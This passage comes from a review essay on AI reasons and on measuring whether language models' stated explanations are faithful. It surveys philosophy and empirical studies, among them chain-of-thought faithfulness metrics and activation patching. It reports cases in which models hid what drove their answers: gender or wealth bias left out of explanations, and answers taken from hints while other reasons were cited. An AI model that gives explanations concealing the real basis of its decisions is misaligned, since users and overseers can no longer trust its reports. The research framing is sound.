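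Zerilli points out that we accept explanations of this kind from people. A town council can explain a ban on tall buildings by citing two or three considerations that mattered to most members, without anyone examining their brains. Zerilli argues that machines doing human jobs should by default meet the same standard. Zerilli therefore allows an explanation to idealise what happens inside the network, so long as it is brief, takes roughly the form of beliefs and desires, and reliably tracks the network's behaviour. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison between people and machines.

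How well an explanation tracks a system's behaviour is weaker evidence than Zerilli suggests. Dressel and Farid, whom Zerilli cites, found that a prisoner's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of one American risk tool, although the tool used 137 variables. An explanation that cited only age and convictions could pass Zerilli's test even if the tool had relied on other variables correlated with them. Similarly, a concern about obesity would make sense of the Chancellor's tax on sugary drinks, and might even predict her next tax, without being her motive. Zerilli also assumes that these networks are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take their "reasons" in good faith. This assumption is reasonable for a network that outputs only a risk score, but it is not safe for a language model, which writes its own justifications and can cite Pythagoras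 after copying its answer from a hint.

### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Graff divides accounts of reason explanation into a causal or dispositional family and an interpretative family, and argues that explainable AI does not provide reason explanations under either family.

On causal and dispositional accounts, a reason explanation identifies the agent's states or dispositions that lead to the action. But having a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, in which the agent treats a consideration as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. In Herbert's case, an XAI tool might report that April's qualifications lowered her score because similar people had left early. This describes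 an influence on a number, but does not show that anything in the network treats the risk that she will leave early as a point against her.

On interpretative accounts, which are closer to the views of Davidson's opponents, a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative "why?" questions about the decision-maker accurately, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. A parole officer who refuses release because of a prisoner's age at first arrest can meet both requirements. Asked why that age matters, she might reply that early offenders reoffend more often and that she wants to protect the public. An XAI tool that reports the same variable cannot explain why it matters. A criminologist could, but the rationale would be the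 criminologist's, not the network's.

Graff concludes that it is better to treat the outputs of XAI tools as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, than as reasons. Calling them reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much. For example, if a system's "reason" is the risk of an early departure, Herbert might assume that the system considered April's letter explaining why she wants to stay.

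Language models that act as agents are a harder case for this argument than hiring systems. For example, a user might ask a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a program that fails a test. The agent reads the error message, writes that a missing file is probably causing the failure, creates the file and runs the test again. The test still fails, so the agent writes that the file was not the problem and looks for another cause.

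The agent's written statement that the error message points to a missing file could fill part of the role of a normative attitude, because it is an input to the passes that choose the agent's next action. A network that only outputs a score has nothing comparable. Researchers can test whether the statement affects what the agent does by altering it. If it does, Graff could still ask what makes it an attitude towards a reason and not just another cause. Boghossian faces a similar question about people, and he ends by treating the ability to follow a rule of reasoning as basic. Smithies would not require the attitude, since the toddler has reasons without it. Graff's argument about causal accounts is therefore most convincing to those who already accept some version of the taking condition.

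A language model can keep answering "why?" questions after the XAI tool has no more to offer, but Graff requires the answers to be accurate. The model generates each answer in new forward passes, which may not have access to whatever produced the original decision. Its willingness to revise an answer does not settle the matter either, because it may do so when a user shows that it was wrong or merely because the user objects. Whether a model meets this requirement is thus an empirical question, and the answer may vary by model or task.

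The coding agent comes closest to meeting the requirement about concerns. Zerilli admits that a parole network does not have a goal in the way a thermostat does, because a thermostat restores its set temperature after a disturbance, while the network only reproduces the responses it learned. The coding agent is more like the thermostat, since it tries something else when its first repair fails. "It wanted the test to pass" describes a concern that anyone can recognise, shows the repair in a favourable light and predicts what the agent will do next. The concern came from a user's instruction, but many of an employee's concerns at work also come from instructions.

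The agent may lack any further concern that makes passing the test matter to it. Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, makes a similar but more general claim, drawing on Wittgenstein to argue that AI systems cannot have moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", roughly the shared activities and responses that give our words their point. An agent would not meet this condition by answering more questions or correcting more mistakes, so the claim is hard to test. It will persuade only those who accept its Wittgensteinian account of reasons.

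### The game of giving and asking for reasons

Another tradition connects reasons with social practice. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that when we credit someone with knowledge, we are placing a claim in the "logical space of reasons", where claims justify or rule out one another, rather than giving an empirical description of a mental state. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap* how Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory of meaning. On his theory, to understand the word "copper", a speaker must know what calling something copper implies and excludes, such as that a wholly copper object conducts electricity and is not wholly aluminium.

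For Brandom, making an assertion is an action that changes the speaker's standing with others. Someone who asserts that a pipe is copper undertakes a commitment and becomes answerable for what follows from it. She is entitled to the commitment if she can justify it. If a listener shows her that the pipe does not conduct electricity, she must answer the objection or withdraw the claim. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. What people do also counts. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave, does not really mean it, because the child does not grasp what the claim requires.

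If Brandom is right, inspecting activations may be the wrong way to look for a system's reasons. A scan of a chess player's brain would not show that her king is in check, because being in check depends on the board and the rules. Commitments likewise depend on a practice that several speakers share. Inspecting activations could still show whether the system has the abilities the practice requires.

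Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot take part in the practice because they cannot assert anything. Asserting something makes the speaker responsible for it, and machines cannot be responsible for what they do. They infer that a machine's output can justify a belief only when some person accepts responsibility for the output. In their view, machines cannot be responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment. We recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies, they say, and could not tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt any. They acknowledge that this explanation is controversial, but say that their argument works with any account on which machines are not full moral agents.

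Assertion may not require moral responsibility. Being answerable for a claim, in Brandom's sense, involves defending it or taking it back, and it is not obvious that this requires being an appropriate target of punishment. Young children give reasons and accept corrections well before anyone would hold them morally responsible for much.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, reaches a similar conclusion from the difference between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit it. A language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and Sambrotta argues that conforming to such regularities, however exactly, never amounts to being bound by a norm. Training with human feedback does not change this, because it adjusts the model's outputs without making the model answerable for them, whereas a child's teachers treat the child as having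 undertaken a commitment. Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, reply to challenges and retract claims, but considers all of this a simulation of assertion.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to defend the opposite view. Marchettoni argues that any AI system that can play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons belongs in the space of reasons, however complex its network. The disagreement is over whether a system that performs well enough in this game thereby counts as a participant. Sambrotta's appeal to training does not settle this, because an ability can develop beyond the training that produced it. For Brandom, a speaker's standing depends partly on recognition by others, so whether chatbots have commitments may depend partly on whether we hold them to what they write. A practical obstacle is that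 commitments need a lasting bearer. A chatbot can defend a claim throughout one conversation and have no record of it in the next, and it is unclear whether the commitment would belong to the model, the conversation or the company.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Muhammad asked the model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, treated its short answer as a set of commitments, and then pressed it with follow-up questions, some of which restated the issue in morally loaded terms. The model wrote about revising its position but did not cleanly withdraw the claims it had given up. People are often vague about what they have conceded too, and one answer from one model cannot show what models in general do. A larger study could record whether a withdrawn claim stays withdrawn and whether the model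 also gives up the claims that depended on it.

### Do language models lack the basing relation?

A speaker can skilfully defend a choice by citing reasons they did not base it on. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models do this because nothing properly links their explanations to their actions. The evidence comes from two technical tasks in which a model makes choices and explains them. In one, it chooses settings for a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In the other, it tunes hyperparameters, the settings that control how another machine learning system trains.

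Chacón Sartori calls an explanation grounded if the mechanism it cites matches the measured changes, and calls a model competent if its choices improve the results. An explanation is coherent if its steps fit together, which it can do without being grounded. The tasks differ in how much the model can observe of the causes at work. Chacón Sartori defines the missing part as

Gap(C, O) = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C),

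where C stands for the true causes and O for what the model can observe. H(C) is the initial uncertainty about the causes, and I(O; C) is the amount of this uncertainty that the observations remove. The gap is 0 if the observations settle what the causes are, and 1 if they give no information about them.

In the compiler task, where the hardware hides much of what matters, the model's success rate was 31 percentage points higher than its rate of grounded explanations. In the tuning task, where the model could observe more, its success rate was 30 points lower than its rate of grounded explanations. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The 61-point difference between these gaps is statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (33 to 91 points). Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability caused the difference, and the tasks differ in other ways.

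Despite these mismatches, the model may still have based its choices on the explanations. Grounding relates an explanation to the compiler, while basing relates it to the model's own choice. Othello's belief about Desdemona was false, but he still acted on it. Similarly, a programmer might choose a setting because she thinks it saves memory, when it actually speeds up the program in some other way. A doctor may also prescribe a drug because of a correct diagnosis and find that the drug does not work.

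The compiler result does give some indirect support to Chacón Sartori's conclusion. People who act on false theories usually succeed only by luck, so if a model keeps succeeding while its theories are wrong, its choices may well come from something else, such as texts in its training data that recommend certain settings. The tuning result doesn't support the same inference, because a model can base its choice on a correct diagnosis and still fail to find the right fix. A more direct test would be to edit the diagnosis before the model chooses. If the model picked the same setting whether the diagnosis identified the memory or the processor as the problem, it probably didn't base its choice on the diagnosis, although the example of the five-legged table shows why even this test can miss a real contribution.

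### Must a thinker be rational?

A system that does not think presumably has no reasons for its answers, however well it performs. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, state their argument as follows:

- If language models think, they are rational.
- If language models think, they are not rational.
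- Therefore, language models do not think.

Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. They hold that a model's premises could only be about statistical patterns among tokens. Such premises do not support conclusions about the world. For example, the fact that "wet" often follows "the streets are" in English text is not evidence that any streets are wet. So if models did make inferences about the world, nearly all of those inferences would be incorrect. Stoljar and Zhang defend the claim that thinkers are rational by arguing that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it does not think than that it is so irrational.

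Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers must be rational. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference, such as a bad step in a student's proof, is still an inference, and inferring is a form of thinking, so anything irrational thinks. This shows that irrational thinkers are possible, which Stoljar and Zhang did not deny. They made a claim about what we should assume when none of a system's supposed inferences is correct, whereas the student presumably gets many other steps right.

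The claim about tokens seems easier to challenge. Researchers can study whether a model's activations carry information about the streets as well as about the word "streets". But as Millière and Buckner warn, activations can carry information about something without representing it.

Gottlieb and colleagues then propose that if language models think at all, they think only by association. Like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, they distinguish inference from association by what can change each. New information can end an inference at once but leaves an association in place. Gottlieb and colleagues claim that a model's transitions change only in the ways associations do. If so, a consideration in a prompt leads to an answer much as the thought of having fun leads a depressed person to gloomy thoughts. The consideration would cause the answer but would not be the model's reason for it.

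The behaviour of chatbots seems to count against this proposal. If a user writes at the start of a conversation that all bananas are really red, a chatbot can then describe the bananas in a fruit bowl as red, with no retraining. Such a quick response looks more like inference than association. A defender of the proposal could answer that the sentence about bananas merely triggers different associations. The two descriptions differ over how the sentence has its effect inside the network, so behavioural tests of the kind Gottlieb and colleagues favour may be unable to decide between them.

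### Asking only for justifiability

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose to do without motivating reasons. They think good explanations would have to supply such reasons and that current explainable AI tools cannot. One such tool, LIME, explains why a black-box model refused a loan to a man named Steve by building a much simpler model that gives the same result in his case. The explanation might be that Steve would have got the loan with a higher income. For another applicant, Stacey, LIME would build a simple model with different weights. Each simple model fits the black box only near one applicant, just as a straight line can match a curve closely at one point but not along its whole length. Babic and colleagues regard such explanations as rationalizations.

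They argue that we can trust a system without such explanations if it is reliable and justifiable. On the account they favour, a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Such a justification requires only normative reasons. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators gave them good reason to trust it. Similarly, appeals judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and do not investigate the judge's true motives. When an algorithm allocates donated organs, people most need to know whether the pattern of allocation is fair.

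Other philosophers also question the demand for explanations. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the reasons people want from these systems may be impossible to extract.

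Taylor also describes what explanations are useful for, which helps to show what the proposal gives up. Someone who is refused a mortgage wants to know what to change before applying again. A justification of the lender's system as a whole does not tell her that, even if it is correct. However, she would only need to know which facts made a difference, such as her short credit history, and not the system's motivating reason. Giving up on machine reasons therefore does not require giving up on causes, which are what matter for this purpose.

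Herbert would lose more. He already has grounds to think that the hiring system is generally reliable, since a trustworthy organisation has accredited it. He wants to know whether it is right about April, and he cannot learn from a general justification whether the system detected something he missed or marked her down for being a Black woman.

People who know nothing about how a system works may also fail to notice that it is unjustifiable. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent organ-allocation algorithm that is fair except that it reduces patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it. But the example also shows why understanding is valuable, because an auditor who looked only at outcomes probably wouldn't think to compare patients by their cars.

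Finally, a justification of a system's past outputs is a poor guide to what it will do in new circumstances. Reliability tests help only if they include the right cases. The model that used the area formula to find perimeters would be right about some triangles and wrong about others. Anyone could justify its correct answers with Pythagoras' theorem and have no warning of the failures.

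## How can the faithfulness of a stated reason be defined and measured?

Suppose Herbert's hiring system ranked April low and gave the written reason that people with her qualifications soon leave. Herbert could use this reason only if he could tell whether it was really why the system ranked her low. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the process behind an output, but their definition does not tell him how to check this. To apply it directly, he would have to compare the explanation with an independent description of the process, which nobody has.

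Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, so readers' ratings measure plausibility instead. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can compile an answer key of correct explanations.

Usefulness is no better as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which it supposedly based each output. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the output is right, and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted commas look odd and make them suspicious, even though the highlights never show what the output was based on.

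Researchers therefore test for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests of their day relied on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

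All three assumptions are doubtful. For example, two programs can sort every list into the same order by different methods, which contradicts the first. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out the further difficulty that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation leaves out part of the process it describes. They asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a yes or no. Researchers have since proposed many, most of which compare what influenced the answer with what the explanation mentions, trace how the model got from the question to the answer, or test predictions.

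### Comparing influence with mention

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare the considerations that change a model's answers with those cited in its explanations. They call the match between them "causal concept faithfulness". Measuring it requires only a set of multiple-choice questions and the ability to query the model many times.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

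A "concept" here is any piece of information in the question that could have been different, such as the candidates' genders. Its causal effect (CE) is the average change in the model's answers when the concept takes another value:

CE(x, C) = average over alternatives c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ).

Here x is the question, C is the concept and Y is the model's answer. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when two probability distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. When the genders are swapped, the divergence of the new distribution (70% and 30%) from the original (26% and 74%) is about 0.42.

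The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the probability that the model's explanation implies that the concept influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. It was zero for gender. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the explanations cite influential concepts more often than unimportant ones.

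The following figures are invented. Suppose a hiring question contains three concepts:

| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Experience | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Languages | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The two columns average 0.14 and 0.45. Postcode is 0.16 above the first average and 0.40 below the second, so it contributes 0.16 × (−0.40) = −0.064. Experience contributes −0.018 and languages 0.006, for a total of −0.076. Dividing by √(0.0416 × 0.365), which adjusts for the columns' spread, gives a correlation of about −0.62. The correlation is negative because the explanations mostly cite experience, although postcode has the largest effect on the decisions.

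Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts, rewrite the questions and judge which concepts each explanation cites. They collect 50 answers to each version of a question, which is too few to estimate each effect reliably on its own. They therefore fit one statistical model (a Bayesian hierarchical regression) to the whole set of questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size. A correlation across three concepts is also unreliable, so they estimate it with a second regression that pulls each question's score towards the typical score for the set.

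One of their real questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One checks the oven, the other asks for help with measurements, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent". For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never cited it. They always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. A simple correlation of the published scores would be −0.50, while the researchers' estimate is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. The score for a single question is therefore very uncertain, even when the individual concepts show an obvious mismatch between effects and explanations.

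The overall score also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of influence that explanations hide. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and the more advanced GPT-4o scored 0.56, though the intervals overlap widely. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid a reluctance to choose between people once the question mentioned their social identity. Matton and colleagues suggest hiding bias may be the more harmful failure.

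A correlation also ignores the general level of the scores. If the invented explanations had cited postcode 95% of the time, experience 85% and languages 81%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though languages hardly mattered. And the method can miss a real influence when concepts overlap, as Matton and colleagues acknowledge. If an applicant's school reveals where she lives, deleting her postcode may change nothing, as with the five-legged table.

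### Tracing the route from question to answer

An explanation can cite the right considerations without having contributed to the answer. This is acceptable in an explanation written afterwards, but people who monitor a model's chain of thought usually hope that the model is using it. Researchers study this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that does not. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this method to chains of thought. The direct effect is the change in the answer when researchers alter the problem but keep the chain fixed. The indirect effect is the change in the answer that comes through the chain.

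Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer, so the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the chain, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: once we know the chain, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
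- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the others. Suppose a model correctly works out in its chain of thought that a triangle's perimeter is 30 cm, then answers 32 because of a hint in the prompt. The chain is not complete, because the hint affected the answer without passing through the chain. If the chain had ended with "so the perimeter is 32 cm", it would have been sufficient even if the model had taken 32 straight from the hint and ignored the chain.

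Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate model and checking how uncertain that model is about the answer. They measure completeness by blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt and recording how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. They measure necessity the same way, but block attention to the chain instead. They also measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's representation, and how much of that sensitivity comes from the prompt and how much from the chain.

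They tested these measures on two models, using only questions where a hint had changed the answer. As judged by four other language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but measuring necessity by blocking access to the chain clearly favored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The agreement with the judges' ranking gives the other measures only modest support, since two models can be ranked in only two orders. That support also depends on treating acknowledgment of a hint as a good standard of faithfulness, which other researchers dispute.

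Blocking access to the whole chain can't show whether a particular step had its effect because of what it said. For that, researchers use interchange interventions, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls activation patching. They run a model on two versions of a problem, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as it should. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with the steps that models write. Their problems used made-up words, so that models could not rely on facts learned in training. With invented names, the procedure is as follows:

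1. The prompt says that Dax's teacher is Wug, Wug's teacher is Blick and Fep's teacher is Zorn. Asked for the teacher of Dax's teacher, the model writes "Step 1: Wug" and answers "Blick".
2. The researchers change the prompt so that Dax's teacher is Fep. The model now writes "Step 1: Fep", and they save its activations at the word "Fep".
3. They return to the original prompt and put the saved activations in place of those at the word "Wug". The text still reads "Wug".
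4. If the model uses the content of the step, it should now answer "Zorn".

Only "Zorn" counts as a success, because any other new answer might mean that the swap merely disrupted the computation. As a check, the researchers also inserted the same activations at random places in the text, which rarely produced the predicted answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces the method to the theory of causal abstraction, in which researchers propose a simple causal model of what a network is doing. The share of swaps that produce the result the simple model predicts, called interchange intervention accuracy, is a graded measure of how faithful that model is to the network.

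Swapping activations requires access to the network's internals, and researchers can predict the outcome only where they know what should follow from each step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a task where they do know this, and it doesn't swap activations. The model first fills in a structured intermediate result, such as a marking rubric, and a fixed rule determines the final decision from it. If the rule adds up the marks and researchers change one mark, only one new total is correct.

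Interchange interventions can also give misleading results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the effect measured by swapping a component's activations combines the component's own contribution and its interactions with other components. Researchers can therefore overlook a component that the task needs.

Another approach uses only the text. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a flawed argument for a different conclusion at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They call the model faithful on that item if it meets two conditions. The first, stance consistency, is that the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or that the text identifies the reason for any change of position. This must hold both with and without the inserted argument. The second, causal influence, is that the inserted argument changes the conclusion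 of the model's later reasoning or its answer. They count only items where the inserted argument opposes the model's original conclusion, since otherwise an unchanged answer would not show whether the argument had any influence. On 7,186 items and 12 models, they classed 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful, mostly because they failed the stance consistency condition.

Read literally, this definition would count a model as unfaithful if it immediately spotted the flaw in the inserted argument, explained it, and returned to its original conclusion. Neither the model's reasoning nor its answer would support a different conclusion, so the argument would count as having had no causal influence, even though the model had responded to it.

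All these methods can also miss a chain that misleads its readers. For example, the program from Levy and colleagues writes a list in which every Catalan number is ten too high, which misleads people who read it. But the list is necessary, because changing a number in it would change what came next, and it is complete, because it contains everything the program needs.

### Predicting the model's other answers

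A reader who knows why a model gave one answer should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) makes this a test of explanations, called counterfactual simulatability. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, giving the reason that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

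*Do Models Explain Themselves?* scores explanations for precision, which is how often a reader's predictions from the explanation are right, and generality, which is how far the explanation applies beyond the original question. The test excludes questions for which the explanation gives the reader no basis for a prediction.

Readers can often predict a model's answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement an explanation brings. They show another language model a question, the original model's answer and a slightly different question, and ask it to predict the original model's answer to the new question. It makes one prediction with the explanation and one without. The normalized simulatability gain is

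NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, they would remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues took most of their questions from tables of real data, such as medical records and personnel files. To alter a question, they replaced it with another entry from the same table that differed in at most two respects. They argue that this is better than changing one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues do, because models may respond to combinations of facts. Using real entries also avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the other method to breast cancer records, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent.

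Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations improved predictions by 11% to 37% on this measure. For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

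These gains don't show that the explanations drew on the process behind the answers. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge, but most of the improvement remained when the explanation came from a model that could not have observed the process.

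In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of five predicting models, which had already seen the full transcript. This differs from the findings of Mayne and colleagues, perhaps because the kind of task was different. Predictive tests are also hard to use for open-ended writing. A reader may correctly infer that a summary will mention the Olympic opening ceremony but can't predict the summary's exact words.

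Some research, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), treats this kind of test mainly as a measure of usefulness. The highlighted punctuation example supports this caution, because an explanation can contain a useful signal without being true. If a hiring system gave "insufficient experience" as its reason whenever it rejected someone for their postcode, a reader who noticed the pattern could predict its decisions very well.

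### Testing the measures themselves

All these measures are substitutes for checking a stated reason against the model's actual reason, which is not known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created a small set of cases with known answers. They altered what a model takes to be true, so they knew which of two explanations fit the altered model.

For example, two altered copies of a model answer the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" One copy has the false information that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation "She is a researcher" should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A measure passes if it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score, and its "diagnosticity" is the share of pairs on which it passes. Choosing at random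 would give 0.50.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures of faithfulness on two models and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that require several facts. Four of the measures alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the words in the question that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. The sixth is a simple predictive test. In the seventh, researchers insert a word into the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word.

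No measure was significantly better than chance in all eight combinations of model and task. Paraphrasing came closest. It beat chance significantly in five, and its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. Some other measures varied widely between models. Replacing the chain of thought with dots scored 0.82 for one model on the fact-checking task and 0.28 for the other. CC-SHAP, applied to chains of thought, scored 0.94 for one model on analogies and 0.32 for the other. The measures were not consistently more accurate for larger models.

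The two measures that gave only a yes or no, the predictive test and the inserted-word test, scored close to zero. They usually rated the faithful and unfaithful explanations the same, which counts as a failure, rather than ranking the unfaithful one higher. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the tests that alter the chain into yes-or-no measures, the score of the test that replaces the chain with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.01 on the fact-checking task. This is good evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness should be a matter of degree.

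A weakness of the study is that it depends on the alterations working. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on analogies, so the scores for analogies are weak evidence about the measures. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote most of the explanations themselves to fit the alterations. The study did not include causal concept faithfulness or interchange interventions, which may do better.

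*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead compares faithfulness measures with labels of whether each chain of thought is faithful. On a set of logic questions, the best of the tests that alter the chain or the options scored about 30 for agreement with the labels, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The test that cuts the chain short did worse than chance for two of the four models.

### Why the measures disagree

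Some of the disagreement arises because the tests reward opposite responses to edited reasoning. A model passes the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same when its reasoning is reworded, and passes the added-mistake test if its answer changes when an error is inserted. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on the added-mistake test, and their paraphrasing scores fell in 8 of 12 cases. An ideal reasoner would pass both tests, but a model that changes its answer after any edit would pass only the added-mistake test.

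Researchers also disagree about how to treat omissions. In their second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined chains that failed a common test because they did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Replacing these chains with dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many such chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a complex computation must leave things out. This defence is reasonable when the stated considerations also influenced the answer, but weaker when the omitted consideration decided the matter, as in the Chancellor's speech, where the one fact she left out was her reason for the tax.

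The measures test different requirements for a genuine reason: that it influences the conclusion, that it does so by the right causal route, and that its effect depends on its content. Causal concept faithfulness tests for influence and then checks whether the explanation reports it. It would detect that April's postcode lowered her ranking, but not whether the postcode did so by the right causal route.

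Finding the same concept active both when a model answers and when it justifies the answer is little evidence that the concept produced the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, broke activations down into features that they treated as concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. Then they removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the direct answer fell. A large fall was only 8% more likely when the two sets overlapped heavily.

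Mediation tests show whether the influence passed through the written reasoning, which is a narrower sense of "route" than philosophers have in mind. An influence can pass through the text and still be deviant. A planted sentence might change an answer merely by confusing the model, much as in the case of Sylvia and the spilled tea. An answer that bypasses the text may also still rest on good reasons. If a model worked out a perimeter correctly within a single forward pass and then described its method accurately, the description would be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but changing it could not affect an answer the model had already given.

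Interchange interventions come closest to testing content, because the output must change in the particular way the new content implies. If replacing Wug with Fep leads the model to Zorn, confusion is an unlikely explanation. Predictive tests are less direct. Someone who treats a principle as a reason in one case should usually do so in similar cases, so GPT-5.2's decision to swerve counts against its stated principle. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the stated reason influenced the decision, since the explanation may cite only something correlated with the real cause.

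None of the measures tests whether the model takes the consideration to support its answer, which Boghossian and Valaris require of a thinker who infers. Smithies does not require this, so on his view a successful interchange intervention would be better evidence of a reason, although it would not settle whether the answer rested on the step in the right way.

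## Do models mention the considerations that changed their answers?

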